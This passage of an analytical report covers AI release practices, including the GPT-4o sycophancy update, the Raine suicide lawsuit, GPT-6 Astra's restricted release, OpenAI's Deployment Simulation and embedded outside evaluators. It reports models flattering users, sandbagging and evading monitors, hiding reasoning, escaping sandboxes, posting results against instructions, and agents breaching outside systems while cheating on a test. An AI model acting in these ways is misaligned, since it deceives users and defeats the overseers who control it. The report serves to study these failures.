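Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge whether its behaviour felt right, a step they called a "vibe check". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

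The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance.

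OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh the favourable figures. It released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise now than it was then, since a company that delayed every release over a vague unease would release very little. But the testers' job was to catch what the figures missed, and OpenAI could have extended the A/B test by a week while it found out what was bothering them.

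### Why approval can train flattery

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but praised the longer explanation of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a software outage.

In the longer account, OpenAI said that it trains models with several reward signals, which score answers by different standards, such as whether they are correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes, including ones to memory and the use of more recent data, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

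A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that $q$ is an answer's score by the company's own standards and $u$ is its score for popularity with users, and that training gives popularity a weight $w$. The total reward is

$$R = (1-w)q + wu$$

Suppose a frank answer has $q=0.8$ and $u=0.6$, while a flattering answer has $q=0.6$ and $u=0.9$. The frank answer scores higher as long as the weight $w$ is below 0.4. If $w$ starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises it only to 0.35, so the frank answer still scores higher. Both changes together raise it to 0.5, and the flattering answer then scores 0.75 to the frank answer's 0.70. A team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

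Training can also amplify a small difference in scores. If flattering answers score slightly higher across many subjects, the algorithm keeps making them more likely, even if no user wanted so much praise.

People rate an answer just after reading it, when they know whether it pleased them but often don't know whether the advice was good. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has called brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and lose money on the plan months later, but the reward signal doesn't include that loss. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude.

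Like the training, the A/B test relied heavily on whether people liked the answers. A model trained to win approval will do well on such a test whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering, so the favourable result was much weaker evidence than it appeared. The expert testers were more useful here because they judged the model by OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

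OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the causes it had identified. The promise to block releases based on testers' impressions is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they never learn about the releases that a company decides against.

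### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, as Replika users had in 2023, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or confidant. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Some commentators took the protest as proof that people had become attached to a model that flattered them. That is probably part of the explanation, but people were not missing the late-April version, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Users also preferred GPT-4o for ordinary reasons, such as its writing style or the routines they had built around it. The protest still showed that OpenAI had done little to prepare for users' attachment. Three months earlier it had written that there was no such thing as a "small" launch, yet it removed a model that many people relied on without a period in which they could use both the old model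 and its replacement.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. According to Orlins in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That was two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death, and the case concerns GPT-4o's earlier behavior.

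His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this argument as an attempt to apply familiar law to a new kind of harm.

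According to Orlins's summary, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans and presented itself as the only one who understood him. It also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing). These claims are compatible with the parents' figures. A message that recommends a crisis line may well mention suicide, so the 1,275 mentions probably include some attempts to help. The flags are more troubling, because they suggest OpenAI's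 software had detected the danger many times while the conversations continued. The full records could show what ChatGPT wrote after each flag, but the logs OpenAI gave the court are sealed.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable is hard to accept, because the company had measured answers about self-harm before releasing GPT-4 and, by its own account, tested later models with questions about suicide. It is still unclear whether a safer chatbot would have saved him.

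On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the case with eleven others and paused them all until a new judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported this and Adam's father had opposed it. Coordination saves the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it can delay the case of a family that sued months before most of the others.

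In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of cases could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A jury therefore probably won't decide what caused Adam's death for a long time.

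Sycophancy has become a central part of the wider litigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and that they treat the flattery as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of the April update supports a charge of carelessness better than one of intent. The company released the model because users liked it and overlooked its own testers' doubts, but it withdrew the most flattering version within days, which it had little reason to do if it wanted flattery regardless of the consequences. A milder version could still have served its commercial interests, and only internal records could show whether that influenced its decisions.

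### What had changed since Bing Chat

| | Bing Chat, February 2023 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | A user's complaint in India | Expert testers felt something was off |
| Favourable figures | 71% of ratings were positive | Users in the A/B test liked it |
| Scale | A million testers within about two weeks | The default model for 500 million weekly users |
| First countermeasure | Ten days after launch | Two days after the rollout finished |
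| Company's explanation | Long conversations and users' tone | Its own reward signals and missing tests |

OpenAI responded faster in 2025 than Microsoft had in 2023 and accepted more of the blame. It could also return to an earlier version of the model, while Microsoft had to restrict a product that had no earlier public version. The A/B test compared two groups of users, which made it closer to a real experiment than anything in the Bing preview.

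But both companies relied on approval ratings, and both expanded access without sufficiently investigating an early sign of trouble. In 2022, OpenAI asked ChatGPT's first users to report harm that nobody was trying to cause, yet in 2025 the safety tests that could block a release still focused on malicious users.

OpenAI also expanded the update from a small test to all users in two days. It could have first given the update to 1% of users, about five million people, for a week. Since the flattery was obvious to users within days, a group that size would almost certainly have complained about it.

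## Restricted release and simulated deployment (to December 2026)

In 2026, two companies used restricted release, which means limiting who can use a model or which of its functions are available. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in April, and OpenAI withheld the most dangerous hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra from the public in September. OpenAI had also begun replaying old conversations with each new model to estimate how often it would misbehave, and both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

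### What OpenAI withheld from Astra's users

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it had first written in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

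Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI had working attacks to go on with Astra, whereas it was mostly guessing what people might do with GPT-2 when it held that model back in 2019.

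OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for security faults but won't create attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to more people doing defensive work.

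Everyone else got the rest of the model, with a monitor that checks its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. If it does, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, but for developers using the API the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test that used tricks for getting around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that Astra would answer at least one of them would be

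$$1-0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

For Sol the figure would be over 99%, though real attempts aren't independent. Astra's refusals are also only the first safeguard. Separate programs look for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them when given a very hard task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra never did. This result is less reassuring because models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through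 a problem before answering. Astra did these things when instructed to, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security rules less often than Sol. But the monitor on the public version relies partly on the chain of thought.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 partly because it had not required a test for it. With Deployment Simulation, which it described in June 2026, the company starts from what people have actually asked ChatGPT instead of from a list of things that might go wrong. Williams and colleagues set out five steps:

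1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
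5. After the release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

If $h_i$ is a conversation up to the cut, $y_i$ is the candidate's reply, and $g_c$ is 1 when the grader finds misbehaviour of type $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, then the forecast from $n$ conversations is

$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_c(h_i, y_i)$$

The last step adds a prediction that users could refute, such as a forecast of 15 lies per 100,000 replies. ChatGPT's release in 2022 had no such prediction.

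Replaying real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified about 99% to 100% of conventional tests, mainly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

Replays are harder to run for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. An unreleased agent could do real damage if OpenAI let it repeat an old task on live systems. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the software's responses, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier responses. To test the imitation, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to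 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulation drew on the files and earlier responses. OpenAI later ran Astra through simulations of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra's replies got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol's. This result is better evidence about ordinary work than results from the deliberately hard tests.

### How well the forecasts matched

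OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7.

The method was particularly good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. OpenAI's existing test used a collection of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the two could be compared and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the existing test 7 times, about as often as guessing would.

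It did less well at estimating the exact rates for GPT-5.4:

| Compared with | Categories | More accurate in |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | Forbidden content | 6 of 9 |
| Assuming that nothing would change | All | 11 of 20 |
| Assuming that nothing would change | Rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |

Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. That assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on rates that changed a lot, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. But OpenAI could only tell afterwards which rates those were.

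The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the live product. It estimates that with a perfect copy of the live environment, its largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The method therefore seems fixable, but a company deciding on a release would not have known which of its 20 forecasts was the worst.

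OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. The team finalized them before looking at the real rates, so it couldn't adjust them to match. But the forecasts used a method the team improved after GPT-5.4 came out, so these exact numbers could not have informed the decision to release it.

### What a replay can't show

OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Red teaming and targeted tests are still necessary for rare but very serious failures.

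The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation. The old model wrote the chatbot's earlier replies, so a candidate that tends to turn hostile over two hours would always take over from a calmer model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts, but those trials were preliminary and used models that weren't known for Sydney's problem. Replacing one reply also can't show how people change after months with a companion chatbot.

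The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations, as well as business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose the private settings for the subjects that trouble them most, which would make the forecasts least representative where a bad reply could do the most harm.

The most basic limitation is that a replay contains only what people asked the last model, and they will ask for other things once a new model can do more. OpenAI tested the method on successive versions of GPT-5, which people used in fairly similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. The method also examines replies one at a time, so it would not have predicted the large number of plausible but wrong answers posted on Stack Overflow.

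Deployment Simulation would have suited the GPT-4o update, provided that someone told the grader to look for flattery, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and OpenAI had plenty of those to replay. But the method depends on earlier users having already met the chatbot in public, and OpenAI had no ChatGPT conversations to replay in November 2022. WildChat, the public alternative, also comes from users. Williams and colleagues got usable forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Outside researchers could use WildChat in this way, but people now hold different conversations from those they held with GPT-3.5.

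### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI found another gap in its tests when it let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the model that had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

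In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. It was working on a public contest whose instructions were to submit results to a public website, and after an hour it got around the restrictions and did so. Other contestants saw the submission and used its method. In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone. OpenAI's safeguards had mostly evaluated one action at a time.

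OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

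OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model may do, and that this supports iterative deployment. The first claim is hard to dispute, since the company's existing tests had missed the behaviour. But the users here were a limited number of OpenAI's own staff, under close monitoring, and the company could stop them all at once. The episode is therefore a good argument for starting small, but it gives much less support to showing unfinished tools to the public, which Altman had defended in 2023 on the same grounds.

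### Harm before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also reached the real systems of outside organisations from test environments meant to be sealed off. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, which had not signed up for any trial, of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

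OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the public version was better contained than the models in the company's own tests. Critics of the 2023 releases had asked for longer private testing, but a private test of a capable agent can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its models, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

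The breach also weakened the case for testing only the finished model. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a check just before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and that outsiders can't examine these procedures by prompting the finished product.

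### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed its safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

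After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release. Outsiders could see OpenAI keep that promise with GPT-6.1. Google, by contrast, had released Bard despite its reviewers' objections.

The same month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face breach together. On 22 October they reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed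 all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had a lot to gain from a quick release, though the timing doesn't show that it hurried.

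### Outside evaluators

Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further by giving independent evaluators roughly employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets.

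Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had started work. The team has company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators work under tighter terms; SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

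Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, pays it directly for its work, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture has such business with Anthropic, so anyone who doubts Anthropic will trust Accenture's findings less than METR's.

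OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
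| Goodfire | The workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that it may publicly explain the limits on its work. Those limits are considerable. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can interview, and Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that the company has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

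Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who dealt with outside evaluators for OpenAI until it fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

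Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Four capable groups will look at material no outsider could see in 2023, but OpenAI can largely set the terms. They also arrived too late to influence GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out the day after the announcement.

### Who gets access and who decides

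Under restricted release, a large firm's security team may be able to use Astra to find flaws in its own software, while a volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of companies may have to wait. The usual justification is that attackers must wait too, and that everyone benefits when the first users get flaws repaired. For example, while testing its defences, OpenAI found a way to attack systems that use Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers have since issued new versions, which protect people who have never used Astra.

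That reply holds as long as the first users examine software that other people depend on and nobody else builds an equally capable model. Students independently replicated GPT-2. Restricting a model therefore gains a company time, and it makes sense to give early access to the maintainers of widely used software, even if they aren't valuable customers.

OpenAI also makes most of the important judgements itself. It defined the Critical level, ran the tests, and decided that its safeguards were sufficient to release a model that had reached that level. In its favour, it knows the model best, and it delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 even though both decisions were commercially inconvenient. But the White House accord under which companies promised outside assessments is voluntary. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80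 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations, but a court can demand internal records that OpenAI doesn't have to show its assessors.

When only selected users have access to a function, fewer people can look for problems in it. Members of the public exposed Bing's hidden instructions within two days and Galactica's invented papers almost immediately. For hacking tools, the reduced scrutiny is probably acceptable, since a stranger who discovers what the tool can do may use it. Embedded evaluators can also examine training data and monitoring records that the public never sees.

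Outside evaluators can't read all the material. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The evaluators are also looking for different problems from the ones people complained about with Sydney or GPT-4o. OpenAI's four assessors are studying deception, monitoring and training. None has announced a study of how people fare after months of talking to a chatbot.
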